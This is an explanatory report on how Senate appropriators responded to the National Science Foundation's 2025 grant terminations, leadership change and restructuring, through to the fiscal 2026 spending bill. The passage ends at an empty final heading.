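# Senate appropriators and the National Science Foundation's 2025 grant terminations and change of leadership

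## The grant terminations, the director's resignation and the senators who fund the agency

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Congress created it in 1950 and gives it a little over $9 billion a year. NSF spends nearly all of that on research and education, through about 11,000 grants in an average year. According to Undark (2025), it provides about a quarter of federal funding for science and engineering research at US colleges and universities.

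In April and May 2025, a few months into President Donald Trump's second term, NSF terminated more than 1,600 grants, meaning that it ended the awards before their agreed end dates and withdrew the unspent money. NSF's director resigned six days after the first round, and its managers then began abolishing whole divisions and cutting staff. The cancelled projects included a detector for AI-made video, research on AI literacy, and a good deal of misinformation research, which studies how false or misleading claims spread and how to detect or counter them. Congress had appropriated the money for these grants, so the cancellations concerned the small group of senators who handle the agency's funding.

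### The subcommittee and its tools

The senators who draft NSF's annual funding bill sit on the Senate Appropriations subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS). The same bill funds NASA and the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chairs the subcommittee. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, is the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party.

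*Subcommittee Memberships of the Senate Committee on Appropriations for the 119th Congress* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, lists nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the CJS subcommittee. The Republicans are Moran, Lisa Murkowski, Susan Collins, Lindsey Graham, Shelley Moore Capito, John Kennedy, Bill Hagerty, Katie Britt and Deb Fischer. The Democrats are Van Hollen, Jack Reed, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Brian Schatz, Jeff Merkley, Gary Peters and Kirsten Gillibrand. A single Republican who sides with the Democrats can therefore decide a vote. Collins also chairs the full Appropriations Committee, whose vice chair, Patty Murray, belongs to the subcommittee only ex officio.

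The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, is separate from the CJS subcommittee, though their names make them easy to confuse. It handles the laws that define NSF's purpose and can investigate the agency, but it does not write the yearly budget. Cruz does not sit on the CJS subcommittee.

Appropriators can instruct an agency in the text of the spending act, which is legally binding, or in report language, which is the set of directions in the committee report or explanatory statement published beside the bill. Agencies usually follow report language because the same senators will write the next budget, but it is not law unless the act makes it so. In a typical example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the report that accompanied the subcommittee's bill in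 July 2025, directs agencies planning layoffs to notify the committee in writing 90 days ahead.

Section 505 of the bill is the clause that applies most directly to a reorganization. It governs reprogramming, which means using money for something other than the specific purpose Congress gave it for. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, an agency must send the committee a letter at least 30 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 5 percent, whichever is less, between programs, projects or activities. For a $2 million program, the threshold is $100,000. Some changes require notice whatever the sum, including relocating offices or employees and reorganizing offices, programs or activities. The committee uses the explanatory statement as well as the bill to determine what Congress provided the money for, so section 505 gives some report language force that it would otherwise lack.

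As described, the clause gives the senators a letter and a month's warning, but no veto. It is also uncertain how far it covers cancelled grants. One award is rarely a whole program, and NSF could spend the recovered money on other awards in the same program without moving anything between programs. But the committee applies section 505 when funding for an activity falls by 5 percent, so the section might cover a program that lost enough awards.

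Another standing clause, section 528, gives each agency 45 days after enactment to submit a plan for spending its appropriation. The law that funded the government for fiscal 2025 contained much the same requirement. That July, the committee complained that NSF had failed to provide a substantive plan. The appropriators therefore had no proper account of how NSF meant to use its money in the year it began terminating grants.

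### The rounds of April and May 2025

NSF had been checking its grants since January for conflicts with Trump's executive orders, especially the one against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Six people told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, had been at the agency since April 14 (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*). Several of them called DOGE the driving force behind the grant cancellations that followed. NSF declined to comment.

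The biologists' federation FASEB described the sequence of events in its *Washington Update* (2025). NSF first disbanded twelve scientific advisory committees, keeping the five required by law. It then froze new awards while staff rechecked them against the order on DEI. On Friday, April 18, it published a statement of its priorities and began sending termination notices.

The statement, which carries the name of the director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, is mostly about efforts to bring more people into science, which "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". It does not mention misinformation. Nextgov attributed the wording on that subject to Panchanathan, but it appears in a list of unsigned questions and answers that NSF (2025) posted below the statement. The agency ruled out research aimed at combating misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that "could be used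 to infringe on" Americans' constitutional right to free speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative". (Malinformation is material that may be true but has been stripped of its context.) NSF traced the policy to an action Trump took on January 20.

The words about speech rights in that sentence might describe only a harmful kind of misinformation research, or all misinformation research. In another answer, NSF listed "misinformation/disinformation", without qualification, among the subjects of awards it had terminated, which suggests the broader reading.

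NSF terminated more grants on April 25, May 2, May 9 and May 15, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* (2025), one of the resulting lawsuits. The termination letters were nearly identical. NSF relied on a grant condition that lets it end an award that no longer serves "the program goals or agency priorities". It told researchers they could not appeal, although its published procedures had normally allowed them to dispute such a decision.

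DOGE announced that the first round cancelled 402 grants and saved $233 million, but Nextgov, using a spreadsheet it had obtained, found around 430 grants worth $328 million. The roughly 28 extra grants cannot account for the $95 million difference, because they would have to average more than $3 million each, and the average in DOGE's figures is below $600,000. DOGE was probably counting unspent money and Nextgov the full value of the awards, though neither explained how it calculated its total.

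The running totals are somewhat more consistent. In *Tidy Tuesday*, the data analyst Thimons (2025) used a volunteer database to count 1,041 terminated grants and $613 million for the two April rounds. NSF told NPR that it had ended another 344 on May 2 (*Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*, 2025). The combined count of 1,385 is close to the "almost 1400" grants, worth more than $1 billion, that Mervis (2025) reported in *Science* on May 8 in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*.

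The counts for the end of May also differ. In a lawsuit filed by sixteen states, NSF's interim head swore that the agency had terminated 1,665 grants by May 28, but the states had counted 1,752 on NSF's public list the day before. The federal judge recorded both figures without reconciling them (Cronan, 2025, *New York v. National Science Foundation*). Nearly 200 of the cancelled grants were part of a general termination of Harvard University's awards, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), and the two counts may have treated these differently. NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, as the volunteers at Grant Witness (2026) note, so the public depends heavily on outside trackers for later terminations.

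### The cancelled work on AI

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, held three NSF grants and thought the one on AI literacy was the safest. Late on the evening of April 18, she learned that NSF was ending it more than a year early, with no official explanation. Her guess, she told the New York Times, was that the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract had drawn attention to the grant (Miller and Zimmer, 2025, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*).

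NSF cancelled a grant at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect photos and videos fabricated with AI. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) includes it among scores of cancelled awards on online content. NSF probably cancelled it because a deepfake detector is meant to counter false material, and the agency had just said it would not fund such work. NSF's stated concern about free speech fits this grant much less well, because a detector only estimates whether a photo or video is genuine, and a platform or government decides separately what to do with the result. None of the abstracts that the New York Times reviewed called for censorship.

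*Federal science cuts roil university labs*, an Associated Press story carried in the Indianapolis Business Journal, describes a third case, a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. This is trustworthy-AI research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, explainable, fair or safe to use. "Bias" is a technical term in that field, but people also associate it with DEI, so a search for one sense would pick up the other. Nobody has confirmed that this happened in the computer scientist's case.

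The best evidence that officials were matching words is a project unrelated to AI. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at Colorado who studied ways around internet censorship in China, also lost his grant. He told Myers that officials might have seen the word "censorship" and assumed he meant to censor them.

NSF does not appear to have targeted AI as a subject. The agency listed AI first among the administration's priorities, and the White House's budget request that spring would have cut NSF by more than half but kept AI research funding level. The Hechinger Report found at least two cancelled studies on improving AI education, which Trump had promised to promote in an April 23 executive order. NSF seems to have cancelled these awards because of something else in their descriptions.

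NSF published no breakdown of the cancelled awards by topic, so the number that funded AI research is unknown. Nextgov found nearly two dozen awards in the first round on disinformation, election security, the protection of cyber-physical systems and a cybersecurity scholarship program, but that group is too mixed to serve as an AI count. The nearest substitute is a table in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* that groups terminated awards by directorate (NSF's large subject departments). Of the 1,043 awards in the table, 85 (about 8 percent) were in computer and information science, worth $44.6 million, and 417 were in STEM education, worth $322.7 million. The total number of awards almost exactly matches Thimons's figure for the two April rounds, so the table is probably a snapshot from then.

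AI's share of the terminations could be higher or lower than that 8 percent. Much computer science is not about AI, while studies of AI education could fall under the education directorate, and studies of how people respond to fake videos could fall under the Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) directorate, which had 266 terminations in the same table. A fair guess is that the terminated AI projects numbered in the dozens, perhaps somewhat more, in a purge aimed mostly at DEI.

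### Where the search terms came from

In October 2024, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Cruz, published a report on NSF grants that they considered politicized. The committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* gives the total as 3,483 grants worth more than $2.05 billion, in five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. According to Undark, the staff had searched more than 32,000 project descriptions from January 2021 to April 2024 for 699 keywords and phrases. Cruz released the full database in February 2025. That April, Democrats on the House science committee published a rebuttal with examples of misread terms, such as "biodiversity", which had counted as a sign of DEI.

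Noam Ross, who helped start the volunteer database of terminated grants, told Miller and Zimmer that many of the awards in it were on Cruz's list. The Associated Press found some but not all of the first round of terminations there, and Thimons concluded that NSF had cut more than Cruz had flagged. The overlap proves little by itself, because two groups of officials searching the same abstracts for DEI would find many of the same grants without consulting each other.

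Court cases produced better evidence of how NSF chose the awards. In its termination letters, NSF told researchers that it had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award. But Brian Stone, who took over from Panchanathan, said under oath in the states' case that an internal panel had reviewed the awards and that NSF had picked them out through "keywords searches and analytics". In the summer of 2026, in a suit by University of California researchers, NSF told the court that it had taken its search terms directly from Cruz's 2024 report, according to Higher Ed Dive. Of the four agencies whose keyword lists were disclosed in that case, NSF had by far the longest.

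So the Commerce Committee Republicans' work did guide which grants were cut, though NSF acknowledged taking only the vocabulary, not the list of grants. This helps explain why the cuts spread so far beyond that list. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026), a summary of the Higher Ed Dive story, gives "ally", "institutional", "historically" and "minority" among the terms. Such words appear in many kinds of abstracts, particularly since the law requires NSF to weigh whether a project widens participation in science, and applicants had learned to address this. Ross told NPR about a cancelled conference on geometry and topology, and supposed that its proposal had mentioned scholarships for underrepresented students.

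LAist quotes the researchers' lawyers as saying that the agencies' signed stipulations show they used "general criteria" and did not assess each grant's compliance or performance. That makes the claim that the grants were "carefully and individually reviewed" hard to defend, though someone at NSF may still have read the abstracts.

The misinformation awards fit this explanation less well. None of Cruz's five categories covers them, and NSF had a separate policy against such research, based on the January order. NSF could have terminated a grant like the Rochester one under that policy alone.

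### The resignation and the restructuring plan

Panchanathan resigned on Thursday, April 24, the day before the second round of grant terminations and 16 months before the end of his six-year term. Trump had nominated him in his first term, and he had stayed on under President Joe Biden. He gave no reason in his *Statement by Director Sethuraman Panchanathan on his departure*. He wrote that he had done all he could, called NSF "an extremely important investment" and thanked Congress for its bipartisan support.

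Panchanathan's letter to the staff went slightly further, mentioning efficiencies and "reducing our commitments" and urging "a thoughtful approach to efficiencies and investments". Zhang (2025), in *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*, took this as an apparent allusion to the cuts. *Science* had reported that the White House wanted to reduce NSF's budget by 55 percent and its staff of about 1,700 by half. In a passage that NASA Watch reproduced, the journal suggested that these orders "may have been the final straws". That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. The first terminations had gone out under Panchanathan's own statement of priorities, and some of his employees did not see him as a victim. One NSF worker, in an email quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NSF director resigns*, complained that he had been "conveniently absent throughout this whole time".

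Stone, the agency's chief of staff, took on the director's duties until the White House could install a successor. The deputy director's post was also vacant. Stone was still acting director in February 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026), so for at least ten months the appropriators dealt with an agency that had no Senate-confirmed director.

Right after the resignation, NSF again offered its employees paid leave in return for quitting and warned them of "significant workforce reductions". On May 8, staff learned that the agency would abolish all 37 of its divisions, the units within its eight directorates. NSF said it wanted fewer senior executives. Program officers choose the strongest proposals after outside review, but the division director gives final approval for all but the biggest grants. Mervis also reported that a new body, its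 members not yet chosen, would recheck proposals NSF had flagged over DEI, even after a division director had approved them. In a follow-up, *Trump officials take steps toward a radically different NSF*, Mervis reported that clusters for artificial intelligence, quantum information science, biotechnology, nuclear energy and translational science would replace the divisions.

NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a staff memorandum of May 9, gave figures for the plan. NSF would cut senior executive positions, some of them already vacant, from 143 to 59. It would cut temporary staff, many of them scientists on loan from universities, from 368 to about 70. It would also close its Division of Equity for Excellence in STEM within 60 days and lay off everyone in it. The savings would go to "Administration priorities". NSF began the layoffs in the equity division at once. Section 505 calls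 for 30 days' notice of reorganizations of this kind.

On May 9, before NSF could carry out its planned layoffs, a federal judge temporarily blocked layoffs at several agencies, including NSF, in a suit brought by a federal employees' union. NSF told its staff that it was suspending the plans "until further notice", and on May 12 it rescinded the closure of the equity division and the dismissal of its 15 to 20 employees. Because the order concerned layoffs, it did not clearly protect temporary staff, whose appointments NSF planned to let expire, and it did not help researchers who had lost their grants. NSF sent out the next round of grant terminations on May 15.

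## Statements, letters and hearings before the July 2025 markup

Less than a month before NSF sent its first termination notices, the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee were already in a dispute with the White House over the agency's fiscal 2025 construction funding. They are not known to have objected jointly to the terminations.

### The cancelled construction money

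The dispute went back to 2023, when the two parties capped annual spending but made a side deal that let Congress exceed the caps by labeling some ordinary spending as an emergency. Emergency money is exempt from the caps only if the President also designates it as an emergency. Without that designation, it could push spending over the caps and trigger automatic cuts across the government, so spending laws release the money only after the President has designated it.

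The continuing resolution that funded the government for fiscal 2025 contained $12.4 billion of this emergency money, including NSF's entire $234 million for building research facilities. On March 24, President Trump approved 16 of the emergency items and rejected the other 11, including NSF's. In his message to Congress, printed in the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025), he wrote that Congress had "improperly designated" the rejected items under a deal with Democrats to evade the spending caps. He acted on the advice of Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

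Susan Collins and Patty Murray objected three days later in a letter to Vought (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). The law makes each emergency amount available only if the President "so designates all such amounts", and they argued that this left Trump "a binary choice" between approving all the amounts and approving none. A president who could pick among the items would in effect have a line-item veto, which the law does not give him. They added that administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had read the clause their way, and that the White House could have asked for an exception before Congress passed the law.

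The senators had the stronger case on the wording. Vought's memo to Trump described the money as "contingent upon the President subsequently so designating such amounts", leaving out the word "all". The White House's stated reason doesn't explain its choices either, because Vought wrote that "none of the spending" was truly for emergencies, yet he wanted Trump to approve some of it. Trump approved a construction account at NASA but rejected the one at NSF. He seems to have chosen by preference, which Collins and Murray said the law did not allow.

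But Collins and Murray's argument gave them little leverage. If the President must designate all the money or none, approving only part of it releases nothing, so the items Trump had approved were also in doubt, as the senators themselves pointed out, citing $8 billion in housing assistance. Enforcing their reading could have cost them the money they still had. They set no deadline and made no specific demand, though they warned Vought that such surprises would make cooperation harder. The White House did not immediately respond to Picon's request for comment (*Millions in science funding in limbo after Trump's rejection*, 2025).

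The joint letter did not mention NSF. In a separate statement, *Senator Murray Statement on Trump's Sweeping New Illegal Cuts* (Office of Senator Patty Murray), Murray called the decision "unlawful," and her office listed the NSF account among the losses. *NSF Construction Budget Defunded as Trump Challenges 'Emergency' Spending* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the agency had requested $154 million for a computing center in Texas, whose supercomputer was expected to be a hundred times better for AI work than NSF's leading system. It had also requested $60 million for Antarctica, partly to replace an ice pier that had failed three times in 12 years. NSF declined to comment on what would happen to these projects.

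The White House did not change its position. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, January 2026) still described the 2025 construction money as cancelled.

### Democrats' letters and the May 20 event

In early February 2025, before NSF had terminated any grants, subcommittee Democrats Chris Van Hollen and Jack Reed led a letter to its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, with 11 questions to answer by February 13. The letter, published in the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Reed, Colleagues Demand Answers About Trump's Efforts to Restrict*, asked whether NSF would terminate existing awards, whether DOGE staff were at the agency, and how any layoffs would comply with section 505, which requires notice to appropriators before a reorganization. So NSF knew three months before its May restructuring plan that these senators would apply section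 505 to it.

Twenty-five senators signed the letter, none of them Republicans. Of the subcommittee's eight Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen, Jeff Merkley and Gary Peters signed along with the two organizers, while Chris Coons, Brian Schatz and Kirsten Gillibrand did not. No reply from NSF is publicly known.

Van Hollen's main public response to the terminations was a press event on May 20 with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who is not an appropriator. They called it mainly to oppose the White House's plan to cut NSF's budget by 55 percent in fiscal 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Van Hollen and National Leaders in Science, Education, Industry Condemn Devastating* counts 1,530 terminated grants worth more than $1.1 billion, but Van Hollen's quoted remarks are about the proposed budget. He promised to fight Trump's attacks on science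 "with everything we've got". The Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Senators, Science Leaders Discuss NSF Cuts* reports that he also raised the cuts NSF had already made to STEM education programs, which had lost more grants than any other field.

In an earlier statement, *Cantwell Statement on Resignation of NSF Director Sethuraman Panchanathan*, Senator Maria Cantwell called the planned budget cut "a deliberate dismemberment of America's innovation engine" by Vought and DOGE.

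The most detailed questions after the terminations came from outside the Appropriations Committee. On May 20, the Massachusetts Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey sent a letter with 11 questions to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and asked for answers by June 3 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They asked whether he knew the criteria for reviewing grants, whether NSF would abolish its divisions, and who was in charge of the agency until it had a new director. They also reported that NSF had cancelled more than 250 grants in Massachusetts. No reply from Kratsios is publicly known.

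Panchanathan had answered an earlier letter that Warren and Markey sent in February. In his April 4 reply, he said NSF staff had led more than 450 review panels, made over 700 awards and paid out more than $1.7 billion, but he gave no time frame for these figures. The senators' staff checked public data on new awards and concluded that NSF appeared to be falling far behind typical years. NSF began terminating grants two weeks after Panchanathan's reply.

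Democrats on the House science committee wrote to NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, on May 8 to ask how the agency was choosing which grants to terminate, according to COSSA's *Latest from the White House (May 13)*. That committee oversees NSF but does not fund it. Senator Patty Murray and two other senior Democratic appropriators demanded a full list of terminated grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical research agency, according to her office's *Murray, DeLauro, Baldwin Blast Director Bhattacharya for Terminating Thousands of Active NIH*. They are not known to have asked NSF for a similar list.

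### Requests for a hearing

Scientists and universities pressed the appropriators to do more. On May 3, thirteen former NSF leaders urged them to reject what they called a "draconian budget plan". The signers included France Córdova, NSF's director for much of Trump's first term, and Dan Reed, whom Trump had appointed to the National Science Board, which governs NSF, according to E&E News' *13 former NSF leaders to Congress*. Because both had served under Trump, the appeal was harder to dismiss as partisan.

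On May 28, two associations of research universities wrote to Collins, Murray and their House counterparts, with copies to Jerry Moran and Van Hollen. They asked the appropriators to settle a plan for how NSF would spend its 2025 money, hold a hearing on its budget and reorganization, and fund it well in 2026. They objected mainly that NSF was reshaping itself around a budget Congress had not yet considered. This was a fair reading of the agency's plans because, according to COSSA, NSF had said its restructuring reflected "proposed future budgets", although Congress had given it about $9 billion for the current year.

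The associations also objected to organizing NSF around a few favored subjects, including AI. They gave the example of a bacterium that NSF-funded biologists found in Yellowstone's hot springs in the 1960s. It later made possible the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that nobody had been looking for and that doctors and forensic laboratories now use every day. The letter did not mention the terminated grants. About fifty scientific societies and universities did call the cancellations abrupt, but they wrote to the committees that oversee NSF, including Ted Cruz's, rather than to the appropriators.

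The day before the associations wrote, Murray and Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, complained to Vought about missing spending plans for agencies across the government. They accused OMB of misleading Congress about how the administration was spending public money (DeLauro and Murray, 2025). In July, the Senate committee still considered NSF's plan unsatisfactory.

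The subcommittee does not appear to have held a hearing on NSF between March and early July. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) publishes a weekly calendar of science policy events. *The Week of April 28, 2025* (2025) and the next three issues list Senate appropriations hearings on biomedical research, the Environmental Protection Agency, health, energy and the Interior Department, but none on NSF. In May 2024, by contrast, Panchanathan was due to testify before the Senate appropriators alongside the head of NASA, according to AIP.

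The subcommittee could have held a hearing despite the vacancy at the top of NSF, because it had other people to call. Stone was running the agency and gave sworn statements about the terminations in court. Victor McCrary was acting chair of the National Science Board. A third possible witness was Alondra Nelson, who resigned from the board on May 13, partly over DOGE's influence on grants, and argued that the board's role had been "strategically neutralized", according to AIP's *The Week of May 19, 2025* (2025). Senators could have asked Stone how NSF had chosen which grants to terminate and whether it had given the notice that section 505 requires. As chairman, Moran was best placed to call a hearing.

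### The administration's defense and the Republican appropriators

NSF said little publicly to defend the terminations. It told NPR that the 344 grants it ended on May 2 "were not aligned with agency priorities", according to a story carried by Michigan Public (2025). It had presented the previous round as part of its commitment to "research opportunities for all Americans everywhere". When it announced the closure of its equity division, it said it would continue the programs required by law.

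The White House was more explicit in its budget request, which aimed the NSF cuts at climate, clean energy, "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences", low-priority subjects and efforts to broaden participation in science, according to AIP's *The Week of May 5, 2025* (2025). Kratsios made a different argument on May 19, telling the National Academy of Sciences that researchers would be freer to "creatively partner with industry and philanthropy".

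Two speakers at the Van Hollen and Cantwell event answered Kratsios the next day. Arati Prabhakar, President Joe Biden's science adviser, said that companies pay for research they expect to lead to products, but not for research that builds up over years in many laboratories and serves whole industries. Córdova, by then president of the Science Philanthropy Alliance, said that industry and philanthropy could not replace government money. Kratsios's argument is also a poor defense of the terminations, since a researcher who loses a grant halfway through a project has little time to find a new sponsor.

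None of the subcommittee's nine Republicans is known to have commented publicly in these months on NSF's terminations, its director's resignation or the restructuring plan, though some may have raised the matter privately. Their views on research cuts at other agencies varied. At one hearing, John Kennedy of Louisiana defended NIH's attempt to cap overhead payments to universities at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs, while Collins called the cap "arbitrary" and "poorly thought out". NSF adopted the same cap in May. Shelley Moore Capito praised DOGE's cuts in general but criticized those at two federal research operations in her state, West Virginia.

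These remarks suggest that some Republican appropriators would resist cuts they thought careless or harmful to their states, but they contain little about grants on misinformation or diversity. The clearest Republican support for NSF's new direction came from senators outside the subcommittee. Cruz had been arguing against diversity programs in NSF grants since before the terminations, and in May Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a bill to repeal diversity requirements for the scientific workforce.

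### AI and misinformation in the responses

The Democrats who mentioned AI did so to argue for NSF's budget. Murray's office cited the Texas computing center. At the May 20 event, Cantwell listed AI among the fields in which American competitiveness depended on research, and Van Hollen said ChatGPT would not exist without early NSF investments. The White House also wanted to maintain NSF's AI funding, so these remarks did not conflict with its position. The remarks also did not help the researchers who had lost grants for AI literacy or deepfake detection, since NSF had not cancelled those grants out of hostility to AI.

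The February letter led by Van Hollen and Reed mentioned neither AI nor misinformation, and the published accounts of the May 20 event do not mention misinformation. Warren and Markey named "misinformation on social media" among the subjects of the cancelled grants, but none of their 11 questions was about that research. In one, they asked Kratsios how each of seven executive orders should change the country's research priorities. The seven included the orders on diversity programs, energy and foreign aid, but not the January 20 action on free speech that NSF had given as its reason for ending misinformation research.

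## The fiscal 2026 spending bill, from the July 2025 markup to the January 2026 law

The annual spending bill gave the appropriators more leverage than letters did, because it sets NSF's budget and can attach conditions to it. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for the agency, less than half the previous year's amount. Appropriators in both chambers refused to cut that deeply, and Congress settled on a figure near the Senate's in Public Law 119-74 (U.S. Congress, 2026).

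| Stage | NSF total | Change from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 law | $9.06 billion | |
| White House request | $3.9 billion | −57% |
| House bill | $7 billion | −23% |
| Senate bill | $9 billion | −1% |
| Final law, January 2026 | $8.75 billion | −3% |

The 2025 figure is somewhat too high as a baseline, because it includes the $234 million in construction money that Trump refused to release. Without it, NSF had about $8.83 billion, and the final law cut that by less than 1 percent. The law also provides $251 million for construction without the emergency label, so this time the money does not depend on a presidential designation.

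NSF has six accounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress generally sets amounts only for whole accounts but may give directions about particular programs in the act or its accompanying statements. The Senate bill and the final law both kept the main research account at its 2025 level of $7.18 billion. The final law cut STEM education from $1.17 billion to $938 million and agency operations from $448 million to $355 million, about a fifth in each case. The operations account pays NSF's staff, so that cut made a smaller agency likely.

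### The July markup

The full Appropriations Committee began its markup of the Senate bill on July 10, but a dispute over the FBI's headquarters delayed approval until July 17. On July 1, the Justice Department had notified the appropriators that it was reprogramming money from the fiscal 2016 and 2017 budgets for a new FBI building in the Washington area. The government had earlier picked a site for the building in Maryland, Chris Van Hollen's state.

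Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat who sits on the full committee but not the subcommittee, offered an unsuccessful amendment to restore cancelled grants. In her reply, Susan Collins referred to the "apparent arbitrary nature" of the terminations. Her remark went further than anything the subcommittee's Republicans are known to have said publicly about NSF's terminations that spring. But the bill also funds the Justice and Commerce Departments, so she may not have been referring to NSF in particular.

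The committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 10. All 15 Republicans supported it, along with the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff. Patty Murray and Van Hollen, the subcommittee's ranking member, voted against it, as did five of the subcommittee's other Democrats. Although the bill gave NSF 99 percent of its previous budget, Van Hollen opposed it, most likely because of the FBI building.

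### Notice of terminations, layoffs and reorganizations

In the bill text, the committee responded to the grant terminations only by requiring notice. Section 505 already called for 30 days' notice of reorganizations and of larger shifts of money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *S. 2354* (2025) extended this requirement to ending an award "for no longer effectuating the program goals or agency priorities". NSF had used almost the same words in its termination letters.

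The addition would have removed much of the doubt about whether section 505 covers cancelled grants. It set no minimum amount, so a single small award could trigger it, and it applied to money from earlier years that NSF could still spend. But NSF could have argued that reusing the money within the same program was not reprogramming.

The clause would have given the senators time to object before researchers lost their money. It would also have made it hard for the agency to carry out five rounds of terminations in four weeks, as it had that spring. But it would not have restored any grant or let the senators veto a new termination.

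The senators also wanted notice of layoffs. The committee's report asked for 90 days, but only the 30 days required in the bill text would have been law. Another new clause barred agencies from submitting section 505 notices after July 1, 2026, except when life or property was in danger. That would have made it difficult to begin a reorganization in the last three months of the fiscal year.

In its report, the committee repeated its "long-standing requirement" that NSF notify it before reorganizing. The committee did not mention NSF's plan, announced in May, to abolish all 37 of its divisions, or ask whether the agency had given notice.

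### The penalty for the missing spending plan

The Senate Appropriations Committee penalized NSF for failing to provide a substantive spending plan for 2025. The Commerce Department and NASA had also failed to provide one, and the committee announced that it had "curtailed the flexibilities" of all three agencies to transfer money between accounts. Its bill allowed NSF to move no more than 3 percent out of any account and to increase no account by more than 6 percent. Under those limits, NSF could have added at most $60 million to its education account.

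This penalty had little bearing on the changes under way at NSF. The agency does not need transfer authority to move money between subjects within the research account, which holds about four-fifths of its budget. It could shift funds from social science to AI without coming near the 3 percent limit, though section 505 might require it to notify the appropriators.

Section 528 of the bill set a more precise requirement for the next spending plan, which had to be signed by the head of the agency and be at least as detailed as the 2024 plan. The senators were stricter with NASA, which could not spend the money until its plan had gone through the section 505 procedure. NSF could legally begin spending without a plan, as it had in 2025.

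### AI, social science and education

The committee's passages on AI are all report language. The committee sets the 2024 amount as a floor for AI research and commends NSF's investments in the field. It also provides $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers shared access to computing power, and requests a briefing within 90 days on the pilot's progress and future costs.

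The committee used weaker wording for trustworthy-AI research and set no amount. It "encourages" NSF to fund work on the transparency, interpretability and explainability of AI, so that people can better understand why models produce particular outputs. It suggested including this work in a pilot program that Congress authorized in 2020 for fast-moving research topics. Agencies generally treat "encourages" as advice and "directs" as an instruction, so NSF could decline without breaking even an informal commitment.

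The committee also encouraged AI education for students outside computer science, with outreach to community colleges and minority-serving institutions. This is similar to the AI literacy work that NSF had cancelled in April, but the committee did not link the two.

The committee set a funding floor at the 2024 level for SBE, the directorate that the White House had attacked as "woke". It praised SBE's research on public health, security, education and "the interface between humans and technology", and noted that SBE funds more than half of the behavioral science done at American universities. It encouraged the directorate to support research leading to practical guidelines on how organizations should deploy AI systems, including those systems' limitations. Studies of how people respond to fabricated videos would fit the committee's description of SBE's work, but the passage did not require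 NSF to fund them.

All of these sums were minimums set in the report, not in the bill. For STEM education, the bill itself required NSF to spend at least the amounts in a table in the report, which gave those figures legal force. The table covered $839 million of the $1 billion account, including about $199 million for seven programs that support minority-serving colleges or groups underrepresented in science. The requirement was the strongest protection the senators gave to any of NSF's grant programs, and it covered work the administration was trying to end. But it applied to programs rather than individual awards, so NSF could have cancelled one grant and spent the money on another in the same program.

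### What the committee did not mention

In the report's chapter on NSF, the committee does not mention misinformation research, the cancelled AI grants or the more than 1,600 terminations as a whole. The closest it comes is a passage on Research Experiences for Undergraduates, which pays for students to work on research projects. The committee wrote that it was "dismayed" by the many cancellations in this program in 2025 and set a floor at the 2024 level, but it did not ask NSF to explain the cancellations.

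The committee was blunter about research facilities. The administration had proposed closing one of the two detectors of LIGO, the observatory that discovered gravitational waves. The senators directed NSF to keep both running and provided at least $49 million for them. They also rejected proposals to end NASA science missions, warning that cancelling them "without clear justifications" could hinder scientific progress. They did not apply this argument to NSF's grants, although the agency had sent researchers nearly identical termination letters.

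The committee also did not mention in its report that NSF had no director, though it urged the administration to fill vacancies at the International Trade Commission, a smaller agency in the same bill. It noted that DOGE employees were working at another smaller agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and demanded a report on how the EEOC would protect private information from them, but it included nothing similar about DOGE's presence at NSF. Members may have raised these matters privately, or avoided them to keep Republican votes.

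### The House bill and the January agreement

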